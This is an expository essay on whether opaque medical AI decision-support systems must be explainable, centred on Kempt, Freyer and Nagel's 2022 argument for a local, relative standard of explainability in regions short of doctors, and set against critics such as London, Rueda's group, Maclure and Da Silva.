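# Justice and the explainability of medical AI: the argument of Hendrik Kempt, Nils Freyer and Saskia Nagel

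## The dispute over opaque medical AI, 2019 to early 2022

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician or health worker. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that nobody, including their developers, can fully determine how they produced a given recommendation. Some medical ethicists hold that doctors should not act on advice that no one can explain, while others think a well-tested record of being right is enough. A smaller group thinks the answer depends on circumstances. In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022), who belong to this group, ask whether it may differ between places with many medical experts and places with few. Their argument grew out of a dispute that began about three years earlier.

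### Opacity and two ways around it

Much computer output needs no special explanation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a machine that multiplies 32,984 by 5,398. The rules of multiplication explain the result, and the user knows them. The developers of a neural network, by contrast, supply examples with known answers, such as photographs of healthy and diseased retinas, and a training procedure adjusts a very large number of internal weights until the outputs match the answers. The developers understand the procedure, but the finished weights do not amount to any rule that a person could state.

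Explainability is a matter of degree and depends on who receives the explanation. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) defines it as an explainer's ability to give a particular recipient an explanation at a particular level of detail. A system can therefore be explainable to a statistician but not to a nurse.

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output afterwards, leaving the model unchanged. Justin Blackman and a co-author (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, give the example of heat maps on radiological images. A network classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and the added method then estimates how much each region contributed and colors the image to match. The radiologist learns which part of the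 lung mattered but not which feature of it, and the estimate can be wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, concedes that such explanations only approximate the model but holds that they can still make clinicians and AI more accurate together. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024), however, points to signs that clinicians catch fewer of a model's major errors when the model appears explainable. Both could be true, since a heat map that helps with ordinary cases may also make a wrong answer more credible.

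A person can follow an intrinsically explainable model directly, without an added method. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built one that predicts a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that a hospital can admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. They used the records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each. Their model is a sum of 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features, and a doctor can view each term as a graph. In the graph for asthma, having asthma *lowered* the predicted risk of dying. This pattern was real in the data, because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below the average. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to admit would have withheld that treatment from the people who needed it. A doctor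 can see the asthma term in this kind of model and delete or redraw it.

In the 1990s, an earlier project on the same problem had found the same pattern in a readable, rule-based system. The team inferred that their more accurate neural networks must have learned it too. They decided not to use the networks on patients, mainly because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

The readable model that Caruana and colleagues tested was slightly more accurate than an opaque one, although many writers assume that readability reduces accuracy. Its chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random patient who survived was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests (an opaque method) and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, and the models used a table of patient records with 46 features. The results provide little evidence about X-rays, where the model isn't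 given such a list.

### London's double-standard argument

In 2018 Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, in *AI4People*, proposed adding a principle of "explicability" to the four that bioethicists commonly use: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. Under the new principle, it must be possible to say how an AI system works and who is responsible for the way it works. A year later the philosopher Alex John London argued that such demands hold AI to a standard that doctors do not meet. Freyer and colleagues credit London with introducing what others now call the double standard argument.

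London argues that doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. People expect doctors to have the kind of expertise a structural engineer has, but knowledge of disease is less complete. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because engineers know almost all the relevant causes and can derive the answer from general laws. London's medical examples are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and lithium, whose effect as a mood stabilizer researchers still cannot explain. Chan (2023), who thinks physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, repeats these examples in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* and calls London's argument the best objection to that view.

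Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. London concludes that where causal knowledge is thin, careful testing gives better grounds for trust than a good theory does, for software as well as drugs. He argues that regulators should limit a system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, as they limit a drug to named conditions, and that researchers should test it against standard care in prospective trials. A doctor who picks a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret exposes patients to missed diagnoses. London called a blanket preference for such models a "lethal prejudice", and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defended interpretable medical AI in response to that charge.

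London reads even the asthma case this way. The model was right about who dies under current care, which could be learned from its data, and the mistake would lie in using it to find out who needs care. That is a fair description, but the team of the 1990s noticed the mismatch only because one of their models was readable.

The argument covers both drugs whose mechanism nobody knows and the judgment of doctors, who weigh a patient's age and other illnesses in ways they often cannot explain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued more generally that people may overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold software to an unrealistically high standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argued by contrast that two kinds of situation call for higher standards for algorithms.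 The field has not settled the matter. Freyer and colleagues found 44 ethical papers published between 2016 and 2024 that take a position on medical AI, of which 27 reject a general requirement of explainability and 17 support one.

### Adams's reply

Adams (2023), a medical ethicist at the University of Oslo, later challenged the claim about doctors' judgment in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*. The paper sets out the double-standard objection as a syllogism. If explicability is a principle, then any unintelligible and unaccountable decision-making in medicine violates the ethics it belongs to. Clinicians make decisions this way all the time, so on this argument they constantly violate medical ethics, which hardly anyone will accept. A defender of the principle could restrict it to AI, but would then have to justify the restriction.

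Adams denies the second premise. He accepts the psychological finding that people often misreport the causes of their own choices. But drawing on the philosopher Uwe Peters, Adams argues that experts absorb the norms of their profession in training until they apply them without noticing. An outsider who studies that social environment can therefore find the reasons behind a doctor's decision even when the doctor cannot state them. This is not possible with an opaque model, because its correlations have no reliable link to norms that a profession has examined and endorsed. Adams also sees no reason why an explanation should count only when the decision-maker supplies it.

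This reply seems right about patterns and weaker about single cases. If the doctors at one hospital tend to undertreat pain in some group of patients, their training and shared habits may well explain it, and a reformer needs that kind of knowledge. But it is of little help to a patient who wants to know why a particular doctor sent them home. As Adams grants, AI systems have a social setting too, since people define the features, label the training data and adjust the thresholds. An auditor can also run thousands of altered cases through a model, which nobody can do with a doctor. The remaining difference between AI and doctors seems to be one of degree. The reply weakens the comparison between AI and doctors' minds but not the comparison between AI and drugs, because no study of how psychiatrists train will reveal why lithium works.

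*Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (2019) draws a plainer contrast between doctors and AI systems. Colleagues can ask a doctor to justify a conclusion that looks doubtful, but AI systems of that time were not designed to support a similar exchange. This contrast is more about answering for a decision than knowing its causes, and this kind of responsibility became central to the next contribution.

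### Four goods and two kinds of standard

In April 2022 Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, looked for a position between the two camps. The philosophers, all at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, begin by distinguishing four things that explanation is good for.

The *preconditional* good is that experts should understand their tools, whatever the consequences. The intuition is strong, but hospitals already divide this knowledge among their staff. A radiologist may be able to diagnose patients from MRI images without knowing how the scanner works, and the scanner's operator may understand the machine but be unable to diagnose anyone from its images. Kempt and colleagues also imagine an oracle whose diagnoses are never wrong. Doctors would have no practical need to explain it, but people would still want to know how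 it worked.

The *instrumental* good is better performance. People who understand a system can find its errors and biases and adapt it to new conditions. For example, eye-scanning software that researchers had tested in the laboratory had problems in real use because of details as small as indoor lighting.

The *conditional* good concerns the patient's informed consent and the doctor's responsibility. The authors admit that many patients do not care how diagnostic machines work. They care instead that someone could explain the machine on request. Opaque AI removes this possibility just as software starts to propose diagnoses on its own.

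The *democratic* good is public scrutiny. If developers disclose which data they used and how they trained a system, citizens can debate those choices. The history of racial and gender bias in medicine gives them reason to do so.

The authors call the view that these goods make explanation necessary "no matter what" the absolute view. They defend a relative view, which accepts that the goods are real but makes the amount of explanation required of AI depend on how well people can explain the existing ways of making the same decision. They also distinguish a higher standard from a double standard. There may be good reasons to hold AI to a higher standard than doctors. A double standard is a stricter demand without such reasons, and it does harm when it discredits a promising technology or slows its adoption in clinics.

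### Heuristics as the baseline

As the comparison for a relative standard, Kempt and colleagues reject the textbook picture of a doctor who deduces the diagnosis from established causal relations between diseases and symptoms. In practice, doctors rely on heuristics, which Marewski and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Heuristic decision making in medicine*, describe as simple strategies that ignore part of the available information and use only a few relevant predictors.

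*The power of simplicity*, an article on heuristics, gives the example of a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit to protect themselves against lawsuits. Only about 25% had a heart problem that called for it. One attempted remedy was a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator that ran a logistic regression. It allocated patients better than the doctors had, but the doctors disliked it because they did not understand it. Two researchers then replaced it with a decision tree of three questions, including whether the electrocardiogram shows a certain anomaly and whether chest pain is the chief complaint.

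According to Kempt and colleagues, a doctor who uses a heuristic explains the procedure, meaning why they looked at only a few things, but not the diagnosis. The profession accepts this because heuristics are reliable enough and are often the only workable method under time pressure. Doctors also differ in training and attention, have biases, and cannot say where some of their best ideas came from. The standard of explanation in practice is therefore well below the ideal, and holding AI to the ideal would be a double standard.

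The chest-pain tree is also a problem for this argument, because it is a heuristic and yet an intrinsically explainable model that any doctor could recite. Kempt and colleagues expect doctors to know which heuristics they use and to explain them on request. Heuristics reduce the evidence that goes into a decision, but it is much less clear that they make the decision harder to follow, as a neural network does. Sudden insights and unconscious biases are more like opaque AI, but Kempt and colleagues concede that nothing justifies these features of medical judgment, which doctors and patients live with anyway.

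### The case for a higher standard

Kempt and colleagues argue that AI should be easier to explain than a doctor's own heuristics, because the doctor has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. A doctor chooses a heuristic, can abandon it and order other tests if the result looks unreliable, and can answer for the choice when a hospital reviews a mistake. An AI-DSS is like a heuristic that the doctor cannot abandon, because it usually produces the data on which the doctor bases the diagnosis. If its training data led it to give too much weight to a patient's gender, the doctor would have to answer for a misdiagnosis that they could not have prevented. Doctors can fairly take responsibility only if they can understand how the system operates and how its errors occur.

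How far the argument applies depends on the system. A radiologist can easily disagree with software that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, but a doctor has much less room to disagree with software that condenses hundreds of measurements into one risk score. Blood tests also leave doctors little room to disagree, and nobody expects them to explain the laboratory's equipment. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel accept this comparison. They argue that since doctors cannot meet the demand for explanation by themselves, someone must meet it earlier, when a hospital or health system first introduces the AI.

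### Certification and interpretable output

They model this on drug approval. Regulators judge a drug mainly by its effects in trials and much less by the chemistry behind them, and doctors rely on that process when they prescribe it. Kempt and colleagues support the approach with reliabilism, the theory that a conclusion can be acceptable because a reliable process produced it. They would certify an AI-DSS for its accuracy, precision and reliability, and they refer to Tutt's 2017 proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves drugs. Certifiers could still ask for heat maps or for disclosure of the training data, and a public debate about tolerable levels of error would serve the democratic good. They would not certify a system unless one could claim that it was better than humans.

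In the clinic, Kempt and colleagues ask for *interpretability*, meaning information that lets doctors and patients weigh the risks and benefits of acting on an output, much as a package insert does for a drug. Babic, Cohen and colleagues, whose paper HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarizes, reserve "interpretable" for models with a transparent inner function, but Kempt and colleagues do not require that transparency. They require certification as well as interpretability, because people could read anything into the behavior of an uncertified machine, and a certified one might still give bare results of little use to doctor or patient. London had also wanted validation for specific tasks. Kempt and colleagues add the demand for usable output and the idea that certifiers should be able to explain a system well enough for doctors to rely on it.

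Blackman and a co-author present London's argument alongside a rebuttal that also weakens the comparison with drugs. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but a model can perform much worse when patients or conditions differ from those in its training data, even in another hospital in the same city, so certifying it in one place may give little assurance about its performance in another. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds that an accurate but opaque system can worsen the final decision when a person has to work with it, so certifiers would need to test the doctor and the software together.

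The relative standard also depends on place. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel compare AI with physicians who have learned sound heuristics and can order another test when in doubt. In a clinic without a radiologist, it is unclear whether the AI should be compared with the nurse who would otherwise decide or with a specialist in a distant city whom the patient will never see. An AI-DSS that did better than the nurse but worse than the specialist would pass or fail certification depending on this choice. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel left open which doctors, and in which places, AI should be compared with. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel took up the question later the same year.

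## The 2022 paper: how much explanation is owed where doctors are scarce

In an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel ask whether people in districts without doctors should accept less explanation from diagnostic software in return for care they would otherwise not get. Hospitals that buy such software usually have doctors who can check the results, but in these districts the software may have to take the doctors' place.

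### The argument step by step

1. Diagnosis, analysis and the choice of treatment often demand expert knowledge. Some regions have plenty of it and others very little, and this inequality matters ethically.
2. One possible way to reduce the inequality is to use technology that does not need a human expert on the spot, such as an AI-DSS.
3. Developers mostly build these systems in places with plenty of money and experts, to support the experts in their work.
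4. In practice, the standards for the systems therefore suit those places. They require an AI-DSS to be at least as explainable as the experts' own decisions.
5. Where experts are scarce, the wish to provide at least some care may create pressure to lower the standards.
6. To judge this pressure, one has to know what kind of standard is at stake: absolute or relative, and local or global.
7. The standard to adopt is a local and relative one.

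Steps 1 to 5 describe a situation in which it is tempting to lower standards, but they do not show that anyone should. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel set out to examine this tendency rather than take it for granted. Kempt and Nagel had been wary of it in their April paper with Heilinger, where the three wrote that nobody should lower ethical standards for the sake of a more automated but unethical clinic. They also thought that the chance of better care should count when people decide how much explanation to demand.

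Step 2 is a modest claim. A health ministry could also train more doctors, pay them to move, or have specialists in the capital read scans over the internet. If one of these measures could bring a specialist's judgment to the district as soon and as cheaply as AI could, there would be little reason to accept a less explainable system. The argument is strongest where AI is the only way to provide some kind of care in the near future.

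Step 4 is about expectations more than law, and it is plausible because the software's users differ in what they can explain. A cardiologist who can explain a diagnosis will not want to give a bare number instead, and has to answer for the result. A nurse who could not have explained the diagnosis anyway gives up much less by using the same software. If regulators hold the nurse to the cardiologist's standard, they may keep a useful tool out of the clinic without preserving any explanation that patients would have received without it.

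The argument also needs a premise about justice to reach its conclusion. Nils Freyer, the article's second author, and colleagues supplied one in a later review of the wider debate. They summarize the argument as saying that, for reasons of justice, better access to care in expert-scarce regions may justify adapting the standards of explainability to local ones "until expert accessibility is equalized". This premise permits the use of opaque software but does not require it, and the permission ends when people in the region can see experts as easily as people elsewhere.

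This idea of justice is broadly egalitarian, because the gap between regions makes the adaptation acceptable. A utilitarian might support the same policy because of the number of patients the software would save, but would have no reason to end it once access was equal if the less explainable software still saved more people. A later chapter, *AI-DSS in healthcare and their power over health-insecure collectives*, is more specific and treats relational egalitarianism as the key to justice in global health. On that theory, injustice consists not only of unequal shares of a good but also of some people dominating others or treating them as inferiors. The 2022 argument does not need this theory, because it can start from a gap in access to experts alone.

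### Four kinds of standard

The conclusion depends on two distinctions. One is the April paper's contrast between absolute and relative explainability. The other is about reach, since a standard can hold for the whole world or for one region. A reconstruction of the four combinations could run like this:

- Under a *global absolute* standard, every AI-DSS in the world has to reach the same fixed level of explanation. An example would be a rule that health workers must always be able to follow the steps behind a result.
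- Under a *local absolute* standard, each region fixes a level of its own, without comparing the software with its doctors.
- Under a *global relative* standard, an AI-DSS must everywhere be at least as explainable as the decisions of one group of people. In practice these would be the specialists of well-supplied regions, so this is the standard of step 4 applied worldwide.
- Under a *local relative* standard, an AI-DSS must be at least as explainable as the decisions of the people who now make them in that region.

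The European Union's AI Act shows that an absolute standard can be local. It classes medical devices as high-risk and requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems can interpret their output correctly. Freyer and colleagues conclude that developers must either use an intrinsically explainable model or add post-hoc explanations. They call this standard absolute because it does not depend on how well European doctors explain their own diagnoses. It is also local, since it binds only those who sell or use the systems in the EU.

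A local relative standard is a single rule, not an exemption for poor regions. It gives different results in different places, just as a ten percent tax takes different sums from different incomes. A government can set a local absolute standard as low as it likes, but under a local relative standard it has to look at what its own health workers can explain.

The local standard depends on the size of the region. Many countries have specialists in the capital and almost none in the countryside. If the region is the whole country, the capital's specialists set the requirement for every rural clinic, and the local standard hardly differs from the global one. If the region is a district, two clinics an hour apart may have to follow different rules. The argument seems to require the smaller unit, because it is about the care that patients can reach.

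Kempt, Freyer and Nagel call local relative explainability "ambitious and practicable". It is presumably practicable because a district without specialists can meet it, whereas no one there could match a specialist's explanations. It is probably ambitious because a developer cannot meet it just by pointing out that some care is better than none, and because the requirement rises when better-trained people arrive.

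### An invented example

Invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose that 100 people in each of two districts have a treatable heart disease. A nurse with a checklist finds 60 of them, and a specialist working alone finds 85. A short decision tree, which is intrinsically explainable, finds 75, and an opaque neural network finds 90. All four wrongly alarm the same number of healthy people, so their accuracy differs only in how many cases they find. The first district has specialists, and the second has only the nurse.

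How much anyone can explain depends on the tool and the person using it. With the neural network, the staff can report how often it has been right but cannot say why it picked out a particular patient. With the checklist or the decision tree, the nurse can also go through the steps that led to the result. Because those steps are visible, a specialist can add the medical reasons for them.

Suppose also that the global absolute standard requires the steps. Under the local absolute standard, the district with specialists requires them too, while the other district has decided that a good record of accuracy is enough.

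| Standard | What staff must be able to give | Tools allowed with specialists | Tools allowed without specialists | Most cases found without specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global absolute | The steps, in both districts | Decision tree | Decision tree | 75 |
| Local absolute | The steps with specialists, a record of accuracy without | Decision tree | Decision tree and neural network | 90 |
| Global relative | A specialist's reasons, in both districts | Decision tree | Neither | 60 |
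| Local relative | A specialist's reasons with specialists, the nurse's steps without | Decision tree | Decision tree | 75 |

In the district with specialists, all four standards have the same result. They rule out the neural network and allow the decision tree, which is of little use there except as a second check. Without the network, that district gets 85 cases right instead of 90. The other district gets 15 fewer cases right without the network if the nurse may use the decision tree, and 30 fewer if not. A uniform rule can therefore place most of its burden on the people who already have the least care, which is a good reason to treat this as a question of justice.

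The global relative standard does worst because the nurse cannot give a specialist's reasons, with or without the decision tree. The district therefore keeps its checklist, and 40 ill people go undiagnosed. This result assumes that specialists give medical reasons. If they explain only their procedure, as Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel think doctors who use heuristics do, the nurse could match them by going through the decision tree, and the standard would allow the tree in both districts.

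The local relative standard allows the decision tree but not the neural network, because the network is less explainable than a nurse using a checklist that is very easy to follow. The standard therefore does not open every poorly supplied clinic to opaque AI. Oddly, the network would pass if the nurse had no checklist and worked from impressions they could not put into words. By giving the nurse a checklist, the health service improves care but also rules out the tool that would have found the most cases.

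The standard can also be read more loosely. Freyer and colleagues place the justice paper among works that tie the required explanation to how effective current best practice is, as well as how explainable it is, and among arguments that large benefits, unavailable by other means, may outweigh a lack of explanation. On this reading, the network might pass in the district without specialists, where it finds 30 more cases than the nurse and 15 more than the decision tree, but not in the other, where it finds only five more than a specialist. The looser reading fits Freyer's summary better, since access to care is the reason given there for adapting the standard. But it requires more than comparing explanations. Somebody also has to decide how many extra diagnoses make up for losing the steps, and the comparison with local practice does not settle that.

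### Second-class medicine

In the invented example, patients in one district see a specialist who can give reasons, while patients in the other get a result from a decision tree or, on the looser reading, from a network that nobody can explain. A critic could call this second-class medicine and add that the software may help to preserve the inequality that justified its use, because the health ministry has less reason to pay for specialists once software finds 90 of every 100 cases.

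The April paper makes this objection harder to dismiss, because Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel do not treat the benefits of explanation as relative. Patients without a specialist have the same interest as patients with one in giving informed consent and in someone finding out whether the software is biased against them. If they receive less explanation, they lose something valuable, even when accepting the loss is the best choice available.

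People in places with few doctors may even need explanation more than people elsewhere. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, a 2026 paper about low- and middle-income countries, points out that clinicians in well-equipped hospitals can compare an AI result with further tests or a subspecialist's opinion. In poorer countries the data to confirm a diagnosis are often limited, and the paper concludes that explainability is critical there. On this view, a local relative standard is backwards, since it requires the least explanation where people have the fewest other ways to catch a mistake.

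This is a serious problem for the standard, though how serious depends on what a health worker can do with an explanation. The same paper refers to studies of tools that estimate the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In these studies, post-hoc explanations that highlighted a patient's individual risk factors helped clinicians to interpret and trust the results and to explain them to patients. Greater trust helps only if the result is right, and a nurse without training in heart or lung disease may not be able to tell whether the highlighted factors make sense. The nurse may benefit more from knowing which kinds of patients the tool has failed on, and when to send someone to a hospital despite a reassuring result. A developer can provide this information even for an opaque tool, if someone has tested it in similar clinics.

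A defender of Kempt, Freyer and Nagel could argue that if the ministry bans the tool, patients in the second district will get the nurse and the checklist rather than a specialist's explanation, and more of them will go untreated. A ban in the name of equality would therefore leave them in worse health and hardly better informed. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't address the worry that the arrangement will become permanent.

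Freyer's summary does address this, since the lower requirement is meant to last only until access to experts is equal. A local relative standard also tightens without a new law. When specialists move to the district, regulators compare the software with them instead, and the requirement rises to their level. A local absolute standard would stay low until the government changed it.

But the standard tightens only if specialists come, and it doesn't require anyone to bring them. A government that never hires any could keep the low requirement forever and still comply. Somebody must therefore have a duty to work towards making specialists available. *AI-DSS in healthcare and their power over health-insecure collectives* moves in this direction by demanding a dual strategy of wealthier health systems, which should meet immediate needs and also help communities become independent in healthcare.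 The critic seems to be right about the local relative standard if there is no such duty, but adding one makes the standard look much less like second-class medicine.

### Nobody to compare with

The invented district at least had a nurse. In some places no health worker makes the diagnosis at all, and the illness runs its course. A relative standard then has no human diagnosis to compare the software with. Any software is at least as explainable as a decision that nobody makes, so even a badly tested app that gives no reasons would meet the standard. Software used by the people with the least protection would therefore face the weakest requirements.

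One reply is that somebody nearly always decides something. Parents decide whether a child's fever is worth a day's journey to a hospital, and a shopkeeper recommends one medicine over another. These people can usually explain their choices, so the comparison requires some explanation, but very little. It also seems strange that a shopkeeper's reasons should determine what a software company owes to patients. A regulator could instead use the nearest district with a nurse as the comparison, but this makes the standard less local, and it is not obvious why the regulator should choose that district over the nearest city with a specialist.

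A better reply is to apply the local relative standard only to how much explanation people may demand. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel also asked for certification and interpretable output, and both requirements can still apply when no doctor is present. A village health worker could tell a patient what the software recommends, how often it is wrong and what will probably happen without treatment. The patient could then make a reasonable choice, even though nobody can say how the software arrived at its advice.

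Certification also has a problem of comparison, because the April paper would certify only systems that one could claim were better than humans. Where no one provides care, one could claim that of almost any software. The certifier would have to name a fixed level of accuracy or compare the software with specialists elsewhere. Either way, regulators would apply the same standard of accuracy everywhere and let only the amount of explanation vary with local conditions. This position is less elegant than a purely local and relative one, but it is easier to defend to a patient. The patient may have to do without a specialist's reasons but would at least know that the software had passed the same accuracy test as software in a city hospital.

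## Whether justice requires explanation: the debate since 2022

Kempt, Freyer and Nagel treat justice as a reason to accept less explanation where doctors are scarce, but other philosophers writing at the same time thought justice calls for more. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argued that fairness demands explainable AI when a health service has to ration something, such as donor livers.

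### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

In some theories of justice, whether a distribution is just depends on its results, such as the number of lives saved, and in others on the procedure that led to it. Rueda and colleagues think accuracy matters most in theories based on results, because a bad prediction wastes a scarce resource. They call explainability indispensable in procedural theories, since people need it to see which factors counted, check for bias and hold someone responsible. They draw on "accountability for reasonableness", Norman Daniels and James Sabin's framework for setting priorities in health care, under which decision-makers should publish their reasons and let people challenge the results.

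Their main example is liver transplantation. For about two decades, most countries have given livers first to the patients most likely to die soon without one. A score called MELD estimates that risk from three blood measurements and does not account for the condition of the donated organ. This became a weakness when surgeons began to use livers in worse condition. A patient with a good prognosis who receives a poor liver will probably need another, while a good liver may outlast a patient with a poor prognosis. The United Kingdom therefore adopted a system with 28 variables, 21 about the recipient and seven about the donor. It is harder to follow than MELD, but each variable has a linear effect on the result, so anyone can work out how much each one counts.

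Neural networks match livers to patients even more accurately, but nobody can say how much weight they give each variable. Developers can leave out ethnicity, occupation and home address, yet a combination of clinical measurements may carry the same information. A patient could then drop down the waiting list partly because of where they live, without the hospital knowing.

An auditor could discover some of this without looking inside the network, by comparing how it ranks patients from rich and poor districts. Rueda and colleagues reply that such comparisons do not solve the problem of bias, because part of it comes from inequality in society. That is true, but explaining the network would not remove the inequality either. An explanation can still help a hospital find out whether a gap between groups reflects medical need or the network's use of a stand-in for address, and it gives a rejected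 patient something specific to dispute.

The paper's practical advice is milder than its subtitle, according to which procedural fairness "demands explainability". Rueda and colleagues accept opaque systems in some circumstances. If there are three livers and three compatible patients, accuracy may come first, because nobody will be excluded. They want more caution when some patients will be refused. They also distinguish a prediction from the decision it informs. A hospital that cannot explain the prediction can still explain why it adopted the system, what the developer did to prevent bias and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. They cite evidence that the public would give up interpretability for accuracy. People in one study did so when scarce treatments were at stake, and most members of two citizens' juries did so for kidney transplants, though not for criminal justice.

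### Choosing between patients and access between regions

These two arguments from justice mostly concern different decisions. A liver that goes to one patient cannot go to another, so the patient who loses out has a complaint that somebody should answer. A clinic that uses diagnostic software in one district, by contrast, takes nothing away from patients elsewhere. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel compare a patient who gets a poorly explained diagnosis with the same patient getting no diagnosis, so no patient in their comparison loses out to another.

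Rueda and colleagues would probably agree with much of what they say about that kind of case. They advise letting the trade-off depend on context and available resources, and considering what is lost by not using a system. Both groups therefore reject requiring the same level of explanation for every use of medical AI.

A local relative standard and the procedural view conflict when software is used to ration care in a place with few doctors. Suppose that ten people with chest pain come to a rural clinic, an opaque program ranks them by risk, and the ambulance can take only two of them to the hospital. If the nurse used to choose by impressions that they could not put into words, the program meets the local relative standard, which compares it only with the nurse. On the procedural view, the eight people left behind are owed an explanation, and the shortage strengthens their claim. Such cases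 are not unusual, since staff at a clinic without specialists spend much of their time deciding whom to send to one.

The conflict is smaller if the clinic explains its rule rather than how the program works. It could announce that the two patients with the highest predicted risk go first, publish how often the predictions are wrong, and let anyone ask the nurse to correct a mistaken entry. A poor clinic can do this, but these steps would not reveal a hidden bias in the ranking, so someone outside the clinic would still have to test for one. A local relative standard therefore seems defensible for diagnosis but too weak by itself for rationing.

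### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure reached a stricter conclusion in 2021 from the idea of public reason, which John Rawls made prominent. According to this idea, citizens of a free society disagree about religion and how to live, so those who hold power over them should justify their decisions with reasons that people on all sides could accept. Maclure applied this to algorithmic decisions that affect people's vital interests, including their health, and argued that organizations should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify such decisions.

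Maclure also answered the double-standard argument, which holds that doctors are as opaque as software. Individual minds may well be opaque, but institutions make up for it. Courts give reasons for their judgments, and agencies can review officials' decisions. Nothing similar exists for an opaque network, because engineers cannot translate its weights into a justification in ordinary language.

In 2023 Michael Da Silva replied that this argument is ambiguous. It might mean that people are owed an account of how the software works. But medicine has never met that demand. Doctors prescribe lithium without being able to explain fully how it works, and nobody thinks they act illegitimately. The argument might instead mean that people are owed good reasons for *allowing* the software into medicine. Da Silva accepts this, but thinks a health system can give such reasons for an opaque tool.

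The institutions that Maclure relies on already do this for drugs. Ethics boards review the trials, regulators assess safety and effectiveness, public insurers decide whether the benefit is worth the price, and professional guidelines govern use. Each step produces reasons, and people can contest many of them. Da Silva wants these checks to be stricter for AI, with a higher standard of evidence before sale for systems that keep learning, and regular outside audits after any product goes on sale. Doctors should probably also tell patients that a tool is opaque.

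In one of Da Silva's examples, a tool has long performed well in varied populations, and patients do better when doctors follow it. Then a post-hoc method gives an odd account of which inputs matter. Da Silva would investigate but keep the tool in use. This seems right if the record is that good, since post-hoc explanations are unreliable and withdrawing the tool would harm patients. But the example is very favorable to the tool, and a tool that is new to a country has no such record there.

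Da Silva and Rueda's group also disagree directly, because both appeal to Daniels and Sabin's framework. Rueda's group holds that the framework's demands for openness and appeal support explainability. Da Silva holds that an opaque tool can satisfy all four of the framework's conditions: decisions are public, they rest on relevant reasons that those affected can accept, people can appeal, and regulation secures the other three. The disagreement depends on whether the reasons are supposed to justify the choice of tool or each patient's ranking. A health ministry can defend its choice of a program that ranks patients for liver transplants by showing that it saves more lives than the old score. A patient near the bottom of the list may accept this and still want to know why they rank below someone else. Without an explanation, they could appeal against a wrong blood result but could hardly argue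 that the program gave too much weight to a correct one.

Da Silva's position is therefore stronger on approval and diagnosis than on rationing. It also depends on working institutions. Da Silva describes systems in countries such as Britain, Canada and the United States, and limits the main claim to lower-risk tools that have passed rigorous tests. A region without specialists may also lack a regulator able to run audits. Da Silva's argument would then support using the software there much less strongly than in a Toronto hospital, even though the region has more to gain from it.

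### Two reviews of the literature

To map the whole dispute, Freyer and colleagues searched the databases PubMed, BASE and Scopus in April 2024 for peer-reviewed work in English published since 2016. They found 1,662 records, of which 1,524 were distinct. They read 68 in full and kept 44. To be included, a publication had to give reasons for its position.

Seventeen papers support a general requirement for explainability and 27 oppose one. Of those 27, only 17 reject the requirement regardless of context. The other ten let the answer depend on such things as the risk, the available alternatives or current practice. These ten include both the 2022 paper by Kempt, Freyer and Nagel and the paper by Rueda's group, although the two draw very different lessons from justice. Citing the 27 as a majority against explainability therefore overstates the result.

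The number of papers that favor a context-dependent *level* of explanation is less certain, because Freyer and colleagues give 14 in the abstract and 13 in the main results. The difference seems to come from an article by Holm, which they cite in a later passage on relative standards but not in the earlier one. Including it brings the total to 14. This group is larger than the ten because it includes papers that require explainability but let its degree vary.

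The review has other limits. One person screened the records, though a second author checked the results for plausibility. Freyer and colleagues cite a study in which single screening missed 13% of the relevant records. Freyer is also an author of one of the 27 papers reviewed, and Kempt is an author of three. This is not evidence of bias in the sorting, but it means that the papers do not represent 27 independent opinions. Many of the papers also do not specify how much explanation is needed, so there may be more agreement than the counts indicate.

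*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review by Justin Blackman and Richard Veerapen, covers 34 publications and finds no consensus and no trend over time. On justice, they think many defenders of explainability confuse opaque AI with *autonomous* AI. In their view, fairness gives people a right to understand and appeal a decision, which rules out an opaque system that decides alone. But if a clinician treats the output as one consideration among others, the patient can question the clinician. Blackman and Veerapen add that biased data can corrupt an explainable model as easily as an opaque one.

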